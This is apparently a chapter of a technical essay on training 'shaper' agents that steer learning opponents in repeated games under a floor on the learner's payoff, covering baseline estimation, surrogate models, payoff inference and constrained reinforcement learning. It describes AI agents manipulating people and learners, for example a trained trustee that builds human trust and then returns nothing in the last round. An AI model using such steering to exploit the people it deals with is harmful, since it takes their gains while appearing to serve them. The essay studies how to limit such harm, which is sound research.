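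With only a few runs, though, the measured variation can be badly wrong. If one unshaped Stag Hunt run in ten ends with both players hunting stag, a set of five runs has a 59% chance of not including this outcome. The designer would then see five identical payoffs of 1 and no sign that the true average is higher. Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, after five identical results the designer cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a different outcome that occurs in up to 45% of runs.

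### What matched seeds save

A random seed determines the sequence of random numbers that a program uses. The designer can give a shaped run and an unshaped run the same seeds, so that both learners start with the same luck, and then compare their payoffs. If $X$ is the shaped payoff and $Y$ the unshaped one, the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2-2\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y$$

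where $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$ are the standard deviations and $\rho$ is the correlation between the paired payoffs. Suppose both standard deviations are 1. With unrelated seeds, a margin of 0.1 on the difference takes about 770 runs of each kind. If matching produces a correlation of 0.9, about 77 pairs are enough. The designer has to use the measured variance to claim this saving, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range.

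Matching random numbers often helps less as the trial goes on, because once the two learners have updated to different policies, the same random number can produce different moves. Giving each source of randomness its own sequence helps, since an extra draw in one run then doesn't shift every later draw. In Chicken, though, matching would barely help. Nearly every shaped learner earned about 1, so the shaped payoffs had little variation for the unshaped payoffs to share. Matching also doesn't help a designer who wants only the baseline, because its benefit comes from subtracting one payoff from the other.

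### When the average describes nobody

Unshaped Chicken runs end near either 1 or 3, so the baseline is $1+2p$, where $p$ is the share that end near 3. Five of the ten runs did, which gives an estimate of 2. The 95% interval for $p$ is about 19% to 81%, which puts the baseline between 1.4 and 2.6. More runs would narrow this interval, but 2 would still be off by about a point as a forecast for any individual learner in the experiment, since each earned close to 1 or 3.

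The designer should therefore look at the full distribution of payoffs before averaging them, and check whether anything known at the start predicts the outcome. In the experiment with different move labels, all five runs with N and M ended with the relabelled learner earning 3. With S and G, four runs in five favoured its opponent. Separate baselines for learners with different starting policies would be much more informative than one average across all of them, but would also require more runs, because each group needs its own estimate.

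### Leaving some learners unshaped

A designer who can't copy the learner may still have access to many similar ones. This is usually the case when the learners are people, or models whose owners won't share the weights. The designer can randomly assign each learner to the shaper or the baseline condition before the first move, follow both groups for the whole trial and compare their average payoffs. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the baseline group's average payoff is an estimate of what the shaped group would have earned without the shaper.

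By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the difference within 0.1 takes about 5,900 learners in each group when payoffs lie between 0 and 4. The designer also has to count learners that leave early. If the most exploited learners quit and the designer drops them from the data, the shaper will look harmless. The experiment also leaves one group worse off. In ShapeLLM's Stag Hunt, the unshaped learners would have missed a gain of 2.66 per round, while in its Prisoner's Dilemma the shaped learners lost 0.90.

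A comparison between groups also assumes that shaping one learner doesn't affect another. That assumption fails if shaped and unshaped learners meet. Suppose learners in the unshaped group spend a tenth of their Prisoner's Dilemma rounds with partners that a shaper has taught to cooperate unconditionally. If they always defect, they earn 4 per round with those partners and 1 per round otherwise, for an average of 1.3, which makes the estimated baseline 0.3 too high.

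Spillovers can also hide harm. In Chicken, ordinary players that often meet shaped learners learn to go straight, because shaped learners swerve. When these players later meet the unshaped group, they go straight, and the unshaped learners learn to swerve for a payoff of 1. Both groups now earn about the same, so the comparison shows no harm even though shaping caused the losses in both. The problem is worse if all the learners share one set of weights and a developer updates it with everyone's experience, because then no learner is unshaped.

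The usual remedy is to assign whole groups of learners that have no contact with each other. This reduces the independent information, because learners in the same group tend to end up alike. If the payoffs of two learners in the same group of 30 have a correlation of 0.1, then 3,000 learners provide about as much information as $3000/(1+29\times0.1) \approx 770$ independent ones.

### Fitting a model of how the learner learns

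When unshaped trials are too slow or expensive to repeat, the designer can fit a *surrogate*, a model that imitates how the learner responds to experience. In the best-developed example, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained reinforcement-learning agents to influence people's choices (*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, 2020). Training directly on people would have taken far too many interactions, so they trained the agents on surrogates first.

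The researchers began with records of people doing a task without attempts to manipulate them. They trained a small recurrent neural network to predict each person's next action from their previous action and reward, along with whatever the person could see next. They then froze the network's weights and let an agent practise against it. When the agent later interacted with real people, those people made the choices themselves. In two of the three tasks, the network tracked their choices and gave the agent a running summary of what each person had experienced.

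In one task, people chose between two buttons over 100 rounds. The agent had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each button while trying to make people prefer one of them, the target. It tended to place rewards on the other button when people were unlikely to press it. People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the surrogate. The researchers suggest that differences between the people who supplied the training data and those who took the test may explain part of this gap.

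The surrogate also had to represent the right kind of learner. Agents trained against a model of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps updating its estimate of each action's value, steered actual Q-learners to the target 73.4% of the time. The same kind of agent steered the human surrogate to the target only 58.1% of the time. An agent trained on the human surrogate and then tested on Q-learners succeeded 55.2% of the time, only slightly better than chance. A surrogate that fits one type of learner may therefore be almost useless for another, even in the same simple task.

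The trust game is closer to the games in which shapers operate. In each of ten rounds, a person receives 20 units and decides how much to invest. The experimenter triples the investment and passes it to a trustee, which returns a share. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their surrogate to 232 people who had played with a trustee that chose its repayments at random. They then trained a selfish trustee to maximise its own earnings and a fair one to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible.

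The selfish trustee repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it sometimes returned as much as 75% to encourage a larger investment. The fair trustee also had to build trust, because an investment below 5 units leaves the players unequal whatever the trustee returns. It then adjusted its repayments to the size of the investment. The selfish trustee, tested with 209 people, earned more than the fair or random trustees, while the fair trustee, tested with 155, produced the smallest gap in earnings. Both did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

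These experiments tested whether surrogates were good enough for steering people. To estimate a baseline, a designer would instead run the surrogate with an ordinary partner. This is easier in one respect if the training data come from unshaped learners, because a surrogate is most reliable in situations that resemble its training data, and shaping pushes the learner into unfamiliar ones, a problem known as covariate shift. If the designer has only records of shaped learners, the baseline is the unfamiliar case. Even records of unshaped learners may reflect the wrong baseline. The trust-game surrogate learned from random repayments, and an ordinary human trustee might behave quite differently.

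Some evidence suggests that a learner's unshaped behaviour also predicts how it will respond to shaping. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted networks with only four hidden units to human choices and examined where each person's preferences would settle. In the two-button task, manipulation moved one of these resting points from −0.24 to +1.11 on a log-odds scale. Its position before manipulation correlated at −0.60 with how far the person could be moved, which accounts for about 36% of the variation between people in that movement. This could help a designer identify vulnerable learners in advance, but it doesn't predict the payoff they would have earned if left alone.

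### Why small errors grow

A surrogate can predict each update well and still get the whole path wrong. Suppose that each update adds an error of at most $\eta$ to the predicted policy, and that an existing error becomes at most $L$ times as large with each update. After $E$ updates, the total error is at most

$$\eta\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{E-1})$$

After 50 updates, this is about $10\eta$ if $L=0.9$, $50\eta$ if $L=1$, and more than $1{,}160\eta$ if $L=1.1$. Errors feed back into the data as well as the weights, because a learner with a slightly different policy makes different moves and gets different replies.

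Both kinds of growth can occur in Chicken. When two learners are evenly balanced, a slight difference decides which one ends up going straight, but after they have settled, the same difference hardly matters. A surrogate that is very accurate on average could therefore send many learners to the wrong equilibrium because of a few early errors.

When Dezfouli and colleagues' network followed a real person, it received that person's actual choice after every round, which kept its errors from building up. A baseline forecast cannot be corrected this way because the unshaped trial never happens. The designer should therefore test a surrogate by running it without correction from the first episode to the last and comparing its final payoffs with those of unshaped learners left out of the fitting.

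### Inferring payoffs from behaviour

So far, the designer could see what the learner earns. If the payoffs are private, the designer first has to infer them. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, developed a method for doing this in auctions that sell advertising space beside search results. The search company sees an advertiser's bids but not what a click is worth to the advertiser. Their method assumes only that bidders have low regret, whereas earlier methods assumed that every bidder had already found its best reply to the others.

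For each possible value per click $v$, Nekipelov and colleagues calculate the regret per auction that the bidder would have if $v$ were its true value. Their *rationalizable set* contains every pair $(v,\varepsilon)$ for which this regret is at most $\varepsilon$. If only a narrow range of values has low regret, the bids are informative about the bidder's value. In Microsoft's auction data, they estimated that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their value. Only some of the listings had regret close to zero, and bidders on the rest appeared to be still learning.

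*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) reports an experiment in which the researchers could check such estimates because they had assigned the values themselves. In the experiment, 120 people competed in groups of five over 1,500 simulated auctions. The researchers estimated each person's value as the one that minimised regret in the second half of the game. The overall error was 23% under one payment rule and 26% under another, no larger than with the older methods. But under the rule where bidding one's true value is always best, the error was about 40% for people with the lowest value and 13% for those with the highest. People with low values tended to overbid, which made them seem to value clicks more than they did.

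Shaping can produce the same mistake in a more serious form. Suppose the designer does not know whether a Prisoner's Dilemma learner enjoys cooperating, and lets $v$ be the extra points that each cooperative move may be worth to it. A learner that always cooperates has a regret of $\max(0,1-v)$ per round, which is zero for any $v$ of at least 1. A designer who chose $v$ to minimise regret would conclude that each cooperative move is worth at least one extra point to the learner. In ShapeLLM the true value was 0, and the learner cooperated because the shaper had taught it to. The designer would therefore mistake successful exploitation for evidence that the learner was content. To avoid this, the designer has to estimate payoffs from behaviour that the shaper has not influenced.

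A shaper can play forever and still not learn some learners' payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* gives two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any strategy the shaper uses, there is a no-regret learning algorithm that keeps the shaper below its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games, because the shaper cannot learn the payoffs accurately enough. This is a worst case, and the paper shows that a shaper who knows more about the learner can recover the payoff information it needs. It can do so when the learner has two actions and every update raises the learner's payoff, or when the learner uses a known gradient-based method with known step sizes.

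But steering a learner takes less information than setting a floor for it. To steer the learner, the shaper only has to know which reply the learner prefers to each of the shaper's moves. Suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma learner's payoffs were instead 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, whatever the shaper did. A learner that treats each round separately would behave the same way, because defecting would still earn one extra point. Yet it loses three points in the real game whenever the shaper switches to defection, whereas it would lose nothing in the altered game. The shaper therefore cannot infer this loss from the learner's behaviour, even though this is the harm a floor is meant to limit.

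Auctions avoid this difficulty because their rules set a fixed reference point. An advertiser that gets no clicks receives nothing and pays nothing, so only the value of a click is unknown. Other settings need something similar, such as earnings in money or a score on a task. A learner that plans ahead can also reveal more, for example by giving up a point now to persuade the shaper to cooperate later.

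Even if the designer knew the payoffs perfectly, the learning path would remain uncertain, as it does in Chicken. The designer can combine the payoffs with a regret guarantee to find the lowest payoff the learner could have earned, or with a surrogate to predict the learner's path. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) takes a related approach to bidders. It evaluates a prediction method by its regret under the agent's valuation, whereas the earlier auction work measured how accurately it recovered the set of possible values.

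### Bounding what the data cannot settle

Suppose that half the learners in Chicken earn 1 and half earn 3, both with and without a new shaper. The average effect of shaping is then zero. But the shaper may have changed no learner's payoff, or it may have swapped them all, lowering half of them by two points and raising the other half by two. For a learner that earned 1 with the shaper, the probability that it would have earned 3 without it could be anything from 0 to 1. More trials with or without the shaper would not narrow this range, because no trial shows both outcomes for the same learner.

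Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate such ranges for decisions that unfold over many steps. They start with one observed path and the known probabilities of moving between states, then find the lowest and highest probability of each alternative outcome across all causal models that fit this information. A direct search would be impractical even for small problems. With 10 states and 2 actions, the general method has to consider $10^{20}$ ways of assigning a next state to every combination of state and action. They avoid this search by proving formulas for the bounds.

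Without further assumptions, the range is often too wide to be useful. In one of their examples, a state leads to one outcome with probability 0.4 and to another with probability 0.6, but after a different transition is observed, the counterfactual probability of each could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A popular causal model gives 0.35 and 0.65, which look precise only because the model rules out all the alternatives. Loose bounds also compound. If each of ten updates keeps the learner on a given path with a probability between 0.8 and 1, the chance that it stays there throughout could be anywhere from 11% to 100%.

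Lally and colleagues add two assumptions to narrow the bounds. *Counterfactual monotonicity* means that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the alternative case, and failing to observe a possible outcome cannot make it more likely. *Counterfactual stability* means that the outcome would have changed only if some other outcome were more likely, relative to the observed one, in the alternative case than in the actual case. In their example, the assumptions together reduce the range to exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

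For a floor, these assumptions need more scrutiny. If we treat the whole Chicken trial as one step, monotonicity implies that a learner who ended at 1 would have earned 3 without the shaper with probability at most one half. Stability reduces that probability to zero, because the odds are the same with and without the shaper. The designer would then conclude that shaping had harmed nobody, but only because stability assumes that learners don't trade places. That assumption may be reasonable when chance affects both trials in the same way, but it is much harder to justify when the shaper deliberately treats some learners differently from others.

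The method also needs reliable transition probabilities, and it requires that no hidden factor influence both the actions and their results. For a neural network, the state would have to include the network's weights, so the designer would need to summarize the learner with a few observable features, such as how often it cooperates. Those features might leave out something that affects the learner's next update.

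When the evidence leaves a range of estimates, which end is safer depends on what the estimate is for. Lally and colleagues choose policies by their worst possible reward, so they take a pessimistic view of what an alternative would have earned. A designer protecting the learner should instead use the highest baseline the evidence allows, because the shaper can take the difference if the baseline is too low.

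## Training the shaper under the floor

Once the designer has a figure for the baseline, they train the shaper to earn as much as it can without pushing the learner's payoff below that figure. A standard reinforcement learning framework for such problems is the *constrained Markov decision process*, in which an agent maximises one expected total while keeping others above or below set thresholds. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the prevalent approach to safety in the field.

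### Writing the floor as a constraint

A Markov decision process needs a state that contains everything relevant to what happens next. For a shaper, that includes the learner's parameters, because they determine how the learner plays and what it will become after its next update. Before round $t$ of episode $e$, the state is

$$s=(\theta_L,\;D,\;e,\;t)$$

where $D$ holds the moves and payoffs so far in the episode, along with anything else the learning algorithm stores, such as momentum. The shaper's action is its move. Within an episode, each round only adds to $D$. At the end of the episode, the learner's update turns $\theta_L$ and $D$ into new parameters, and $D$ starts again.

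Each round produces a payoff $r_S$ for the shaper and $r_L$ for the learner. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi\; U_S(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_L(\pi)\ge U_L^0$$

which is the whole-trial floor. Safe reinforcement learning usually puts an upper limit on a cost instead. The two forms match if the designer counts each point the learner earns as a cost of −1 and sets the limit at $-U_L^0$.

The usual way to solve the problem is to fold the constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$:

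$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=U_S(\pi)+\lambda\big(U_L(\pi)-U_L^0\big)$$

This expression is called the Lagrangian. If a policy meets the floor, the lowest value that any $\lambda$ can give it is $U_S(\pi)$. If the policy misses the floor, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the value as low as we like. So a policy that maximises this lowest value also solves the original problem. Writing out the totals gives

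$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{e,t}\big(r_S^{e,t}+\lambda\, r_L^{e,t}\big)\Big]-\lambda U_L^0$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so for a fixed multiplier the designer can train the shaper with ordinary reinforcement learning on the combined reward $r_S+\lambda r_L$.

To find the right multiplier, let $g(\lambda)$ be the largest value of $\mathcal L$ that any policy achieves at $\lambda$. The slope of $g$ is the learner's surplus over the floor under that best policy. The designer wants the lowest point of $g$, so each update moves the multiplier downhill by a step of size $\beta$:

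$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\beta\,(U_L^0-U_L(\pi))\big\}$$

The weight on the learner's payoff rises while the learner falls short and drops when it has more than the floor requires.

Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the final multiplier as a price, which here is the amount the shaper loses when the designer raises the floor by one point. With ordinary-learner baselines, the multiplier is 0 in Stag Hunt, where the learner already gets more than the floor when the shaper pursues its own interest. It is about a third in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 in both Chicken and Matching Pennies. In Matching Pennies, that multiplier makes the combined reward zero whatever happens, so the shaper has nothing to learn from.

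### An algorithm with two loops

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) describes a training method that needs only small changes to accommodate a floor. In an inner loop, a learner with a random starting policy takes 50 gradient steps against a fixed shaper. An outer loop then moves the shaper's parameters in the direction that would have raised its total payoff over all 50 steps, and a new learner starts from another random policy. One version finds that direction by differentiating through all the learner's updates, while the other treats the learner as a black box and tries many slightly altered copies of the shaper. Across 12 two-player games, the trained shaper did as well as the best alternative, such as tit-for-tat, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it did significantly better.

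With a floor, the procedure becomes:

1. Estimate the baseline $U_L^0$ from unshaped trials and fix it before training starts.
2. Give the shaper initial parameters $\phi$ and set $\lambda=0$.
3. Draw $N$ fresh learners from the same population that supplied the baseline.
4. Inner loop: run a full trial with each learner against a slightly altered shaper with parameters $\phi+\sigma\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise and $\sigma$ its size. Each learner updates on its own payoff only. Record both players' totals, $U_S^i$ and $U_L^i$.
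5. Outer loop: move $\phi$ in the direction $\frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_i \epsilon_i\,(U_S^i+\lambda U_L^i)$.
6. Run the updated shaper, without noise, against another batch of fresh learners. Update $\lambda$ using their average payoff.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until both the policy and the multiplier settle.
8. Freeze the shaper and test it against the floor on learners that played no part in training.

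The shaper's policy also needs a memory that lasts the whole trial. In the matrix games, Balaguer and colleagues used a policy that responds only to the previous round, so it could not cooperate in early episodes and then exploit in later ones.

No published system appears to have trained a shaper under this exact constraint, although the relevant work is scattered across several fields and an example may exist. *The Good Shepherd* has the two loops but no floor, and its graphs for the matrix games show only the shaper's return. In a further experiment, four participants paid into a shared fund and the shaper divided the proceeds. The shaper was rewarded for the participants' average welfare, so one participant's gain could offset another's loss. ShapeLLM has no floor either. Constrained reinforcement learning has many neural systems that respect a limit, but the limit is usually on something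 like collisions or energy use, not the earnings of another agent that is still learning. How well shaping and constrained training would work together is an open question.

### A worked example

This small example uses numbers from ShapeLLM's results in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the floor is 1 and the shaper has two policies. One exploits the learner, earning the shaper 3.96 per round and leaving the learner 0.10. These two figures come from play after training, but here they stand for the average over a whole trial. The other policy brings about mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3.

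If the shaper chooses exploitation with probability $x$ at the start of each trial, the expected payoffs per round are

$$\text{shaper: } 3+0.96x,\qquad \text{learner: } 3-2.9x$$

The learner's average payoff stays at or above 1 as long as $x\le 2/2.9\approx 0.69$. The best policy therefore exploits the learner in 69% of trials and cooperates in the rest, which earns the shaper 3.66. A floor on the average allows this even though most learners end up with 0.10. Protecting each learner requires a different constraint.

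Training with a multiplier $\lambda$ has trouble finding this mixture. Exploitation earns a combined reward of $3.96+0.10\lambda$ and cooperation earns $3+3\lambda$, so the two are equal at $\lambda=0.96/2.9\approx 0.33$. Below that value pure exploitation scores highest, and above it pure cooperation does. At that value every mixture scores the same, so the combined reward does not favor 69% over any other mixture.

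Suppose the multiplier starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the shaper fully adapts between updates. While the shaper exploits, the learner is 0.9 below the floor and the multiplier rises by 0.09 per update. After four updates it reaches 0.36, and the shaper switches to cooperation. This puts the learner 2 above the floor, so the multiplier falls to 0.16 and the shaper goes back to exploiting. Two updates later the multiplier is at 0.34 and the shaper switches again. In the long run it exploits in 69% of the updates, because the rises and falls cancel only at that share. Averaged over training, this is the best possible mixture. But the designer deploys one policy, and if training stops at an arbitrary moment, that policy has a 69% chance of being the exploiting one. Smaller steps reduce the multiplier's swings, but the policy still flips every time the multiplier crosses 0.33.

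### Fixed weights, and weights that depend on history

Fixing the weight would avoid the swings, but in this example no fixed weight brings the learner's payoff close to the floor. Any weight below 0.33 leaves the learner with 0.10, and any weight above 0.33 gives it 3. Kushwaha and colleagues point out more generally that a weighted sum needs tuning and doesn't guarantee that the constraint holds.

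Adding the two payoffs together amounts to a fixed weight of 1, which looks generous to both sides here. But the example leaves out the outcome in which the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. The shaper's combined reward in a single round is:

| | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper cooperates | $3+3\lambda$ | $4\lambda$ |
| Shaper defects | $4$ | $1+\lambda$ |

In both columns, cooperating beats defecting by $3\lambda-1$. With any weight above a third, the shaper therefore does better in a single round by cooperating, whatever the learner does, and a learner that faces unconditional cooperation learns to defect. This explains why Garcia Segura and colleagues got a defecting learner when they considered rewarding their shaper with the sum. A shaper that plans over the whole trial has some reason to prevent this, since for any weight below 3 it values mutual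 cooperation more than being exploited. But it has to punish defection to do so, which lowers its combined reward in the short run. An adjustable multiplier also gives the shaper some protection. If the learner settles at 4, it is 3 points above the floor, and the multiplier falls until cooperating with a defector no longer raises the shaper's combined reward.

Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), also puts a weight on the other player's interests, but the weight changes during play. An *advantage* measures how much better a move is than what the player expected on average from that position. Write $A_S^t$ and $A_L^t$ for the two players' advantages in round $t$. Training under a floor reinforces a move in proportion to $A_S^t+\lambda A_L^t$. Advantage Alignment uses

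$$A_S^t+c\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_S^k\Big)A_L^t$$

where $\gamma$ discounts the past and $c$ sets the strength of the effect. With $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, two earlier rounds that each went one point better than expected for the shaper produce a weight of about 1.54 on the learner's advantage. Two rounds that each went one point worse produce −1.54, and the shaper then favours moves that hurt the learner.

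This produces conditional cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents behaved much like tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also tested a negotiation game in which players bid for items. Agents trained with PPO on the sum of payoffs did well with each other, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and still did reasonably well against an agent that always bids the maximum.

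But the weight depends on how the shaper has fared, so it can't serve as a floor. If a shaper has come to expect a steady income from exploitation, each round goes about as well as expected, so its past advantages average out to zero, and so does the weight on the learner. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) show this in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* by splitting the weight into its average and its fluctuations. If the average is 1, that part is equivalent to training on the sum of payoffs, but the average is zero when value estimates are accurate. Early in training, the estimates lag behind an improving policy, so results keep exceeding them and the average weight is positive. They argue that this temporary push towards cooperation helps agents avoid bad equilibria.

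Their experiments also provide evidence against fixed sums when there are many players. In a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk, agents trained on summed rewards failed to find the best joint outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors. Advantage Alignment kept finding it as the numbers grew. The researchers suspect that in a large group it is too hard to tell whose action produced which part of the sum. A shaper with many learners and one combined reward could have the same difficulty. A designer might try both weights at once, using the history-dependent one to discourage the learner from defecting and the multiplier to protect the learner's total.

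### When the multiplier method works

The problem has a solution only if some available policy meets the floor. With an ordinary-learner baseline, a shaper that imitated the ordinary learner would meet the floor exactly. The theory usually requires a policy that strictly exceeds the floor, which is known as Slater's condition. Cooperation satisfies this condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it gives the learner 2 points more than the floor.

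That slack also limits how large the multiplier needs to be. If a policy $\bar\pi$ beats the floor by $\xi$, the optimal multiplier is at most

$$\frac{\max_\pi U_S(\pi)-U_S(\bar\pi)}{\xi}$$

In the example this is $(3.96-3)/2=0.48$, so the designer can safely cap the multiplier there. Without slack there may be no useful cap. For example, under the fixed-strategy baseline, the floor in Stag Hunt is 4, the most the learner can earn. A shaped learner that reaches 3.96 because of occasional stray moves would fall short in every trial, and the multiplier would rise forever.

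*Strong duality* means that the lowest point of $g$ equals the best payoff the shaper can get under the floor. In the example,

$$g(\lambda)=\max\{3.96-0.9\lambda,\;3+2\lambda\}$$

which is lowest at $\lambda\approx0.33$, where it equals 3.66, the same as the best mixture. If the shaper had to pick one of its two policies for good, only cooperation would satisfy the floor and it would earn 3. A gap of 0.66 would then separate the two answers. Randomising closes the gap because it makes every point on the line between the two pairs of payoffs available. For problems with finitely many states and moves, strong duality holds under mild conditions, and the best policy needs no memory beyond the current state.

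Neural networks don't fit these conditions well. A network that randomises separately in each round cannot necessarily reproduce the 69% mixture, which requires one random choice at the start and consistent behaviour afterwards. Giving the network a random number at the start of the trial would make the mixture possible. Training may also get stuck at a policy that isn't the best for the current multiplier, which is a harder problem. Updates to the multiplier are then based on the wrong policy, and the theory no longer guarantees where the process ends.

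The shaper also usually can't see the learner's parameters. Garcia Segura and colleagues include both agents' parameters in the state of their shaping problem, but their shaper sees only past moves. In principle, the shaper can use the full history in place of the hidden parameters, but a trial of 100 rounds with four possible outcomes per round has about $10^{60}$ possible histories. ShapeLLM keeps a running count of each outcome instead, which reduces the histories to about 4.6 million combinations. The counts don't record the order of the outcomes, so a learner that has stopped defecting can have the same counts as one that has just started.

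When the shaper can't see a learner's parameters, the best policy is harder to find, but the designer can still check the floor because the training program records what each simulated learner earned. The practical risk is that the shaper can't tell two kinds of learner apart and so treats them alike, with good results for one and bad results for the other.

### Training with an uncertain baseline

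So far the floor has been a known number. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study constrained problems where the agent must learn the threshold during training. Their algorithm, SPOT, estimates the threshold from samples in a window of recent episodes that grows as training continues. The cautious variant trains against this estimate plus a margin of error, and the optimistic variant trains against the estimate minus the margin. A designer can also blend the two.

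Zuo and He measure two totals over $T$ episodes: the reward the agent lost compared with the best policy, and its shortfall from the true threshold. They prove that under both variants each total grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt T$, the same order of growth as when the threshold is known in advance. The average per episode therefore shrinks, and halving its bound takes about four times as many episodes. In practice the variants still differ, because the cautious one reduces violations but earns less reward.

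The cautious variant seems the natural choice for a payoff floor because it protects against underestimating the baseline. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, if the true baseline is 1 and the cautious estimate is 1.5, this protection lowers the shaper's best payoff only from 3.66 to about 3.50. However, the variant's guarantee assumes that some policy beats the cautious threshold by some margin. With little data, the top of the range can exceed any payoff the learner could earn.

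The margin also shrinks slowly. Suppose a problem has 10 states, 2 moves, 100 rounds and 10,000 trials. Under SPOT's formula, reducing the margin to 10% of the largest possible total at 95% confidence takes about 7,900 visits to each combination of state and move in each round. If the trials are spread evenly over the 20 combinations, each gets 500 visits in each round, and the margin is about 40% of that total.

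SPOT's agent also observes a sample of the threshold at every step, whereas a shaped trial doesn't show what the learner would have earned unshaped. A designer could get the missing samples by running unshaped copies alongside the shaped trials. SPOT handles only small, enumerable problems, and Zuo and He leave deep reinforcement learning outside their scope. Their measure of violation sums shortfalls and surpluses together, so an episode in which the learner gets 3 can offset two in which it gets 0.10. A shaper that alternated between exploitation and cooperation could therefore have almost no measured violation.

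### Getting a final policy that meets the floor

Several papers from 2026 address the swings. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that most guarantees for multiplier methods apply to a mixture of every policy produced during training. To use the mixture, the designer must store every policy and pick one at random for each deployment. The constraint then holds only on average over these choices, and any single policy may violate it badly.

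Their remedy adds a small bonus for randomness, or *entropy*, to the shaper's objective. The best policy then changes smoothly with the multiplier instead of flipping. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, a bonus of strength $\tau$ makes the probability of exploitation

$$x=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.96-2.9\lambda)/\tau}}$$

With $\tau=0.1$, the learner's average payoff reaches 1 when the multiplier is about 0.30, where the shaper exploits with probability 0.69. If each update changes the multiplier by 0.05 times the shortfall, the multiplier reaches this value in about ten updates and stays there. The final policy is now the mixture itself.

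Lu, Lin and colleagues prove that a version of this method brings the final policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and of satisfying the constraint. If the algorithm nearly solves the shaper's problem before each multiplier update, the number of policy updates grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^{2}$. If it starts from a well-trained policy and makes only one policy update per multiplier update, the number grows as $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as many policy updates in the first case and about 11 times as many in the second. Unlike many earlier proofs, this one doesn't assume that training can begin in every possible state. That is particularly useful for a shaper, because the assumption would require starting trials with learners at every possible stage of development. The results cover finite problems and a simple class of policies based on fixed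 features, but not deep networks.

*Optimism* is another way to suppress the swings. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) starts with a simple problem in which one variable is updated to raise a product and the other to lower it. Ordinary simultaneous updates circle the solution and drift outward. In the one-dimensional case with a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by half a percent per step, so after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as large. An optimistic method damps the circling by first taking a trial step to predict where both variables are heading, then using that prediction to make the real update. The paper applies this to language models that must be helpful while meeting safety constraints. If the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, the final policy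 converges to the best one. For a neural network, the paper proves only that the policy reaches a neighbourhood of the best one, whose size depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes how the multiplier responds. For a fixed policy, the optimal multiplier is zero when the constraint holds with slack and the maximum allowed when it fails. The paper's method replaces this all-or-nothing response with a continuous one that can start to act before the average breaches the limit. It emphasizes runs with high rewards after the penalty, which in a shaping problem could include those where exploitation was most profitable. The theory again covers only finite problems, but the paper also tests neural policies on a set of visual tasks with cost limits. In 6 of 18 settings, one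 version got more reward than the human baseline while staying within its cost limit. These results are encouraging evidence that multiplier methods can work with large networks, though none of the limits concerned another learner's payoff.

If the designer trains on real learners, policies that miss the floor during training also harm those learners. Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2017 method that Kushwaha and colleagues describe, is meant to keep every update close to the permitted region by limiting how far the policy can move. Its worst-case guarantee is weak over long trials. With a discount factor of 0.99, a floor of 1 point per round adds up to 100 points. If each update may move the policy by 0.01 in the method's measure, and the new policy's average advantage never exceeds one point in any state, the formula still allows a shortfall of about 1,400 points. Actual violations are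 usually much smaller, but the bound alone does not protect the learner, so training on simulated learners first seems much safer.

### Who gets the gain

In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, both players would have earned 1 without shaping. If the shaper finds the best policy under the floor, the learner still earns 1 and the shaper earns 3.66. In general, whenever the optimal multiplier is above zero, the constraint is tight, so the learner gets exactly its baseline. The shaper therefore keeps the entire gain whenever the floor lowers the payoff the shaper can reach.

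Philosophers discuss similar cases under the name *mutually beneficial exploitation*. In one example, a ship is sinking in a storm and only one tugboat is within reach. The tug's captain offers to rescue the ship for nine tenths of the cargo's value. The owner accepts and is better off than if the tug had stayed away. Many people still think the captain has exploited the owner, because the price reflects the owner's desperation and not the cost or risk of the rescue. On this view, comparing people with how they would have fared alone shows whether they were harmed, but not whether they were treated fairly.

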